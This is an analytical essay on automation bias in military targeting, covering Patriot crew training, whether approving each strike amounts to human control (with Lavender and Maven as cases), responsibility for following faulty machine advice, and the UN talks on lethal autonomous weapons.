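Patriot crews had trained with labels that were always right, so the obvious remedy is to include some wrong ones in training. After the 2003 shootdowns, the Defense Science Board recommended confusing training scenarios that contain surprises. Hawley and colleagues support the idea but warn that surprises alone are not enough, because once a strange event becomes part of the training programme, crews learn it as another fault with a known answer, and the next strange event surprises them just as much.

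Teaching operators general suspicion of automation would not work. If a label is right 999 times in 1,000 and an operator is right 72% of the time, an operator who always trusted their own eyes would reject about 280 correct labels in 1,000 and catch, on average, less than one wrong one. Hawley and colleagues describe situation-specific trust, in which operators rely on the aid in most conditions and learn to doubt it where it is known to fail. For a Patriot crew, that could mean questioning a missile symbol on a track that is flying a friendly aircraft's route back to base.

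This requires the developer to find the weak spots and the army to tell its crews about them, which did not happen with Patriot. Hawley and colleagues ask for "brutally honest" accounts of reliability and cite research suggesting that people can manage an imperfect aid if they know beforehand how it fails. In the same research, an aid that was right less than about 75% of the time was worse than no aid, which is broadly consistent with the icing experiment.

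Operators also need enough skill to judge the system's identifications for themselves. Hawley and colleagues ask whether people can learn to identify aircraft on a system that already does it for them, and suggest that automation may interfere with learning. Training operators to identify aircraft manually first would let them compare their own judgement with the system's label.

The report estimated that American Patriot officers qualified after about eight months and enlisted operators after about nine, and more than half of the enlisted course was about maintenance. Israeli officers needed at least 31 months before they could direct a Patriot battery's fire during an alert. They took regular practical exams, and anyone who failed one came off alert duty. American air traffic controllers took 28 to 40 months to qualify. Hawley and colleagues do not claim that the longer programmes are right,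 and they give no accident rates to show whether those programmes worked better.

The evidence from weapon operators is discouraging but limited. The Army unit that trained on situations like those of 2003 still fired on simulated friendly aircraft far too often, though it had not reached the intended standard. Hawley and colleagues doubt whether even well-prepared operators can always tell when to distrust the machine. Good training of this kind should reduce both wrongful acceptance and wrongful rejection of the machine's labels, because it teaches people when to reject a label, but poor training would probably replace the first error with the second.

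### Accountability and the habits of organisations

People who expect to justify a decision may think about it more carefully. Jovchevski and colleagues summarise an experiment, published by Skitka and her colleagues in 2000, in which people accountable for their overall performance or accuracy made fewer commission and omission errors than people accountable only for a separate tracking task or for nothing.

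This was a laboratory task without weapons, and the result concerns wrongful acceptance. The effect on wrongful rejection depends on what people have to justify. If a crew has to write a report whenever it overrules the software but not when it agrees, agreeing is easier. Jovchevski and colleagues describe such rules as one way organisations make people less willing to challenge a machine. An army could instead ask crews to record the evidence for every strike, including those the software recommended, but each strike would then take longer.

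Kahn and colleagues compared the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis and found that the two systems had very similar modes but that the services ran them differently. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors take part in identifying an aircraft, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual also warned crews that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be faulty.

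The comparison is useful because the technology was nearly the same, but it cannot show that the Navy's way causes fewer wrongful shots, because each service had only a few accidents and a cruiser has more people to share the work than a Patriot van. Under the manual, crews also had to send as many aircraft as possible to look at any aircraft that gave no friendly reply, but if time was short they had to assume it was an enemy. A Navy crew that doubted its equipment but believed it had only seconds could therefore have fired on the Tornado too.

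## Does approving each shot amount to human control?

Good displays and training make it likelier that an operator will notice a wrong recommendation. Many armies rely on a simpler safeguard, which is that nothing fires until a person says yes. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, notes that people often expect a human's involvement to solve part of the ethical and legal problem with automated weapons. The argument behind that expectation has three premises:

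- A person approves each attack before the weapon fires.
- That person has the information and the time to judge the attack.
- If the person refuses, the weapon does not fire.

Therefore a human controls the weapon.

An army can support the first premise with a log of who pressed which button. The other two are harder to show, and even if all three are true, it is not obvious which person is in control.

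### What one approval covers

A person can approve an attack without choosing what the weapon hits. When a Patriot battery shot down an F/A-18 in 2003, the officer had ordered a state of readiness, and the system launched missiles in response. An approval can also cover a class of targets, such as any truck on a certain road before noon.

In September 2026 the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, explained how the group distinguished targets chosen by people from those selected by a system. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, people choose a group of targets if they determine it themselves when planning or carrying out the attack, for example by identifying a particular formation. If they name only a category and the system decides which objects in it to attack, the system selects the targets. Specifying "those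 three trucks behind the barn" would be a human choice, while specifying "trucks carrying rockets" would leave the selection to the system.

This distinction is sensible, but a decision aid can blur it. An operator who approves a box labelled "rocket truck" has picked out one particular object, so the attack counts as human-selected. But if the label was the operator's only reason for picking that object, the machine did most of the selecting.

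### Whether the person can judge

In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) argues that the phrase "human in the loop" creates a false sense of security, because putting a person in front of a machine does not by itself make the machine safer. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, argues in a 2026 paper that automation bias and short decision times turn supervision into rubber-stamping.

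Kahn gives the example of a US Navy F/A-18 taking off from a carrier by catapult. Under the flight manual, the pilot stays out of the loop and watches, because the computer sets the aircraft's angle better than even an elite pilot. The pilot is still responsible for the aircraft. The example suggests that insisting on human control can cause accidents when a machine is more reliable than a person, and Kahn does not conclude that people should do more by hand.

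Targeting differs from a catapult launch in two ways, though. Engineers can test thousands of launches and know each time whether the aircraft flew, whereas an army may never learn whether a man it killed was a fighter. Targeting also requires a judgment about how many bystander deaths an attack would justify.

ARI proposes a law that would guarantee a person at least five seconds before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could get waivers, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. Five seconds would be better than none, but even the quick checks in the earlier ten-second example took six. Commanders could also come to treat the legal minimum as enough time and routinely allow no more.

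Neither time alone nor the share of recommendations a person approves shows that they are judging. Suppose two officers each review 200 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and each approves 95%. The first officer refuses ten recommendations, all of them wrong. The second refuses ten at random and so stops only one wrong strike on average. To tell the officers apart, the army has to find out afterwards which recommendations were wrong.

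### Whether a refusal sticks

An operator's refusal has no effect if it arrives after the veto window has closed or the link has dropped. A refusal can also merely delay a strike if the software proposes the same target on every shift until somebody agrees. If each operator has a 20% chance of approving a certain wrong target, the chance that at least one of five will approve it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

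Designers can prevent this by recording each refusal and its reason with the target, and by letting the software propose the target again only when there is new evidence. This helps less if the pressure to approve comes from people. An operator whose superiors ask about every refusal and never about an approval will soon find it easier to approve.

### Choosing from someone else's list

Even if all three premises hold, and the operator has an hour for each target, sees the original video and can stop any strike, the operator only answers yes or no to proposals. Somebody else decided what kinds of people the software looks for, how likely a match must be before it proposes a target, and how many civilians a strike may put at risk.

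The people who made those decisions are human too, but control may then rest mainly with a commander who set a rule weeks earlier for thousands of strikes, and much less with the person pressing the button. The dispute over Lavender is partly about this division of control.

### Lavender and the twenty seconds

Israel's military used two systems, Lavender and Gospel, in its campaign in Gaza after October 2023. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew Lavender was wrong in about one case in ten.

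At 20 seconds each, 37,000 names would take about 206 hours, so one officer could approve all of them in 26 eight-hour shifts. An error rate of one in ten would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked. Checking a target's sex would catch only women marked by mistake, not men the system had wrongly taken for fighters. If the account is accurate, the person approving each attack could not judge it.

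The Israeli military denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

In a footnote to the paper on their West Point experiment, Kahn and colleagues also write that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Citing 2024 reporting by Elizabeth Dwoskin, they say the use of Lavender likely reflected the level of confidence that commanders accepted, meaning Israel's rules of engagement. The footnote does not report an investigation, but its explanation does not depend on operators making hasty decisions.

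If the software's confidence scores are accurate, 10 of every 100 people it rates at 90% are not fighters, and 40 of every 100 it rates at 60% are not. When a commander lowers the minimum score from 90% to 60%, an operator can study each file for 20 minutes, follow the rules exactly and still approve many more non-fighters as targets. If the errors came from that decision rather than from operators failing to check, a stricter threshold would have helped more than longer reviews.

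Both versions could be partly true, since practice may have varied between units and from week to week. People set the rules in both, so neither shows that the machine was in charge.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The US military's Maven Smart System combines data from many sensors and uses computer vision to help people find targets. Kahn and colleagues report that US Central Command used it extensively in the 2026 war with Iran, where it gave senior commanders information in minutes instead of hours or days and helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time. According to ARI, press reports said that the Pentagon was using Anthropic's AI model Claude inside Maven.

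Kahn and colleagues also cite an earlier result in which 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed over 2,000 support staff. They say Maven cut targeting time by a factor of 100, but that figure may describe staff rather than speed, since 2,000 is 100 times 20. Either way, the result does not show which work the software replaced. Maven could have removed drudgery and left the judging to people if the 2,000 staff mostly searched files and copied coordinates, but if some of them were checking each other's work, it removed some of those checks too.

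ARI says the operations against Iran also produced documented targeting errors, and that it is unclear whether analysts can assess the software's recommendations and step in. On 11 March 2026 a group of US senators wrote to the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, asking for answers about the bombing of a school and other civilian casualties. The letter doesn't establish that Maven proposed the school as a target or that anyone approved the strike in a hurry. An old map, a wrong coordinate or a weapon that missed could produce the same result without any automation bias.

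An inquiry can settle whether an approval amounted to human control only if it publishes what the approving officer saw, which sources the officer opened, and when. Such details rarely become public. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) notes that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in individual attacks.

Critics and defenders of such systems often argue from the number of strikes, which can't show how long anyone deliberated. Suppose a command approves 1,000 strikes in a day:

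| People approving | Hours each works | Average time per strike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 1 min 26 s |
| 10 | 12 | 7 min |
| 50 | 12 | 36 min |

Planners may also have prepared many of the targets long in advance. If 900 of the 1,000 were bases and launch sites that analysts had studied for years, and approving those took almost no time, the ten people in the middle row would have had 72 minutes for each of the other 100. The same average could equally result from spending hours on a few famous targets and seconds on each of the rest.

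A high number of approvals is still a good reason to ask how many people were giving them. Long deliberation does not guarantee a correct decision, since the Americans who killed ten civilians in Kabul had followed the car they struck for about eight hours.

### Distance and the moral buffer

An operator may have the time and evidence to judge an attack and still not feel responsible for it. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) uses the term "moral buffer" for an interface feature that lets operators feel less responsible for their actions, either by making the consequences seem remote or by making the computer seem to be the one deciding.

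One of Cummings's examples is a military mission-planning tool whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog. She thought it could make planning people's deaths feel like a game, and rejected the defence that it would relieve stress. Her other example is APACHE, a hospital program that predicts when further treatment would be futile. It was meant only for consultation, but she warned that overworked staff could come to treat its output as the decision to end life support, and could tell themselves that the computer had made it. The dog is a weak example because she had no measurement of its effect on planners, though an experiment with and without it would be easy to run. The hospital example is closer to a targeting system, where an operator can also tell himself that he only confirmed a recommendation.

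For the effect of distance, Cummings relies on the psychologist Dave Grossman, who argued that soldiers resist killing less the further away they are, and on Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which people thought they were giving another person electric shocks. She reports that 70% refused to continue when they could see the victim and 35% when they could not. This somewhat overstates the effect of seeing the victim, because 60% refused when the victim was in the same room, and the 70% comes from a version in which they had to press the victim's hand onto a metal plate. Grossman drew on the claim by S. L. A. Marshall, an American military historian, that most riflemen in the Second World War did not fire, but later historians found little sign that Marshall had gathered his figures systematically.

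A drone crew is also an odd case for a theory about distance, because it may be on another continent yet watch one man for days and then see what the missile did to him, whereas a bomber crew never sees the people a few kilometres below. The evidence suggests that this work can affect drone crews psychologically. Otto and Webber (2013), in a study for the US military's health surveillance centre, compared 709 American drone pilots with 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft and found similar rates of mental-health diagnoses after allowing for age, deployments and earlier problems. Chappelle and colleagues (2014) surveyed about 1,100 drone operators and found that roughly 4% reported symptoms severe enough for post-traumatic stress disorder. That is lower than usual estimates for troops returning from combat, but the operators faced no physical danger.

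The evidence on reluctance to fire is mixed. The Uruzgan drone crew hoped to see rifles, while the helicopter pilots, who were much closer, stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing. This fits the idea that nearness restrains people, but the pilots had also just seen something the drone crew had not. In the Israeli experiments, personnel became warier of an AI's recommendation when a strike would harm more civilians, the opposite of what a buffer should do.

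Screens probably don't make most crews indifferent. But distress usually comes after the strike, while a moral buffer works before it, so an operator can follow a label without much thought and later be distressed by the video. Surveys of distress therefore count against Cummings's claim that distance creates a moral buffer, but hardly bear on her claim that handing the decision to the computer does. A small study gives that second claim some support, since its 29 computer science students tended to hold computers at least partly responsible for errors.

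One of her remedies is to involve as few people as possible in each decision, because people in groups tend to feel less responsible. This conflicts with the advice after Kabul to add someone who questions the team's conclusions. Giving each person a separate question to answer, such as who else is in the courtyard, would keep the additional reviewer and make it clear who had failed to check.

### Responsibility for following faulty advice

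Suppose a decision aid labels a minibus as a rocket launcher, an operator approves the strike, and the passengers die. Kahn thinks assigning responsibility is straightforward in principle, because militaries already have rules for doing so when a ship runs aground or an aircraft crashes, and will make similar ones for commanders and operators of autonomous systems. Under the UN expert group's draft working text, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, states and individuals likewise remain responsible at all times because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines".

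Criminal courts may find it harder to act on that principle. Coco asks what would have happened if the aircraft that Patriot destroyed in March 2003 had been civilian. The war crime of attacking civilians generally requires an intention to attack them, and an operator who sincerely believed the system when it labelled the target a missile would have lacked that intention. Automation bias could then work as a defence, because the more the operator trusted the machine, the less they would have known about the real target. An operator who noticed the mistake and deliberately let the attack go ahead would have no such defence.

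Some lawyers hold that recklessness, meaning knowingly taking a serious risk, can be enough for a conviction. That standard would cover an operator who suspected that the aid had mislabelled the target and approved the shot anyway. It would rarely cover an operator whose aid had been right 999 times in 1,000, since trusting it was reasonable. Operators with the most reliable aids would therefore be the hardest to convict. This is fair to them, but it means victims' families would often see no operator held criminally responsible.

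Other people can be responsible even when the operator isn't guilty. A commander who accepts a 60% confidence level knows that many targets will be wrong, and a developer who hides a fault knows something the operator doesn't. A state can also owe compensation for what its forces did, even if no court convicts anyone. Coco argues for changes in law, organisation and technology to counter automation bias, which makes sense because a prosecution comes too late to help the people on the minibus.

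Holding operators fully liable for every wrong approval also carries a danger. An army could give an operator only ten seconds and a target label to decide with, then put all the blame for a mistake on that person. The approval would protect everyone else from blame without giving the operator more control.

### The American rules

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. Kahn says the United States chose the quoted wording deliberately, to cover the full range of systems and make clear that people remain responsible when a weapon is autonomous. In 2026 the White House told the Pentagon to review the directive.

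This flexibility is a drawback because nobody can calculate an appropriate level. The directive's interface requirements, such as clear feedback on the system's status, are more concrete. They would have helped the officer who did not realise that "ready" meant "fire", but they would do little for an operator who has a clear display and a correct status light but is shown a mislabelled truck. The directive also sets no minimum time for a decision, a gap that ARI wants Congress to fill.

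The directive also puts most scrutiny on weapons that choose their own targets. Senior officials must approve many of these before development and again before fielding. A weapon that strikes only what an operator has selected does not need that review, and software that recommends targets is not a weapon. These rules treat an operator's selection as a real check, which is the premise most in doubt.

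Under provision G of the 2023 *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, states should train the people who use or approve the use of military AI, so that they understand its limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by October 2024, but it is not binding. The provision relies on training, which Parasuraman and Manzey found did not reliably prevent the bias, and it doesn't mention decision time or the evidence shown on the operator's screen.

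### The Geneva text

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its May 2025 draft, as Kahn and colleagues quote it, called for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias. By December the wording was "prevent and mitigate". Both versions included the qualifier "as much as possible". Prevention is the more ambitious aim, but without "detect" the clause no longer calls on states to check whether their own operators over-trust the software. When In den Bosch summarised the agreed elements in September 2026, he described a broad range of measures to reduce risk and did not mention automation bias, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

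Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text affirms the need for human control and judgement, but that states including Russia and the United States insisted on weakening it. The UN group removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. These matter when an operator approves a shot, because the operator can't judge a recommendation without some idea of when the system fails. The month before, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had called adequate predictability and realistic testing essential to meaningful human control. In den Bosch says the text still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects, which partly covers what was removed.

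The final text describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by a person operating it. Two features of that wording bear on approval:

- It depends on what a system can do, so a weapon with both an approval mode and an automatic mode, such as Patriot, seems to qualify even while its crew is approving each shot.
- It depends on whether a person intervenes and not on how well. A drone that cannot fire without a yes appears to fall outside it, even if the person says yes in two seconds.

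The text is less clear about targeting software. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari points out that the text covers components "operating together", where earlier drafts required them to be functionally integrated. Read literally, it could include sensors and analysis software that are not weapons, if they can feed data to an autonomous weapon. States might then have to review such software for legality before using it. Sari doubts that this was clearly intended.

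### For and against a treaty

The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

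The conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the others settled for "develop". According to A News, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that a binding treaty was still possible.

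At a preparatory meeting in September, supporters of a treaty explained why they wanted one. Austria argued that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way, and that another round of discussion would not settle what ten years of talks had left open. South Africa and Switzerland thought that only extending the talks would waste the agreement already reached. In a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2026) before the November conference, Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International warned that autonomous weapons could become entrenched in military practice unless negotiations began first.

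Russia replied that existing humanitarian law already applies in full and saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It also claimed that autonomous weapons can reduce harm, and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. The United States said that experts needed more time to work out how existing rules apply, and proposed that states share information on their own practice. India worried about stigmatising new technology and slowing legitimate research. Turkey insisted that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not mean constant direct control. It also insisted that the text must not become the basis of a treaty.

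Opponents of a treaty are right that the law already forbids attacks on civilians and requires precautions. But it does not specify how long an officer must look at a target or what the officer must see, and the Air Force's inspector general found no violation of the law of war in the Kabul strike. States could agree on such details without a treaty. The American proposal to compare practices might help if states disclosed decision times and refusal rates, which they have had little reason to do. A treaty would put more pressure on them, but if it required only "human control", they could still count a two-second approval as control.

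The ICRC wants binding rules that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restrict the rest. After the conference, the ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate such rules, and it points to a UN resolution that 163 states supported in October. The ICRC's proposed prohibitions would cover a drone that hunts for people by itself, but they would not clearly cover an officer working through a list of names, because a person still approves each one.
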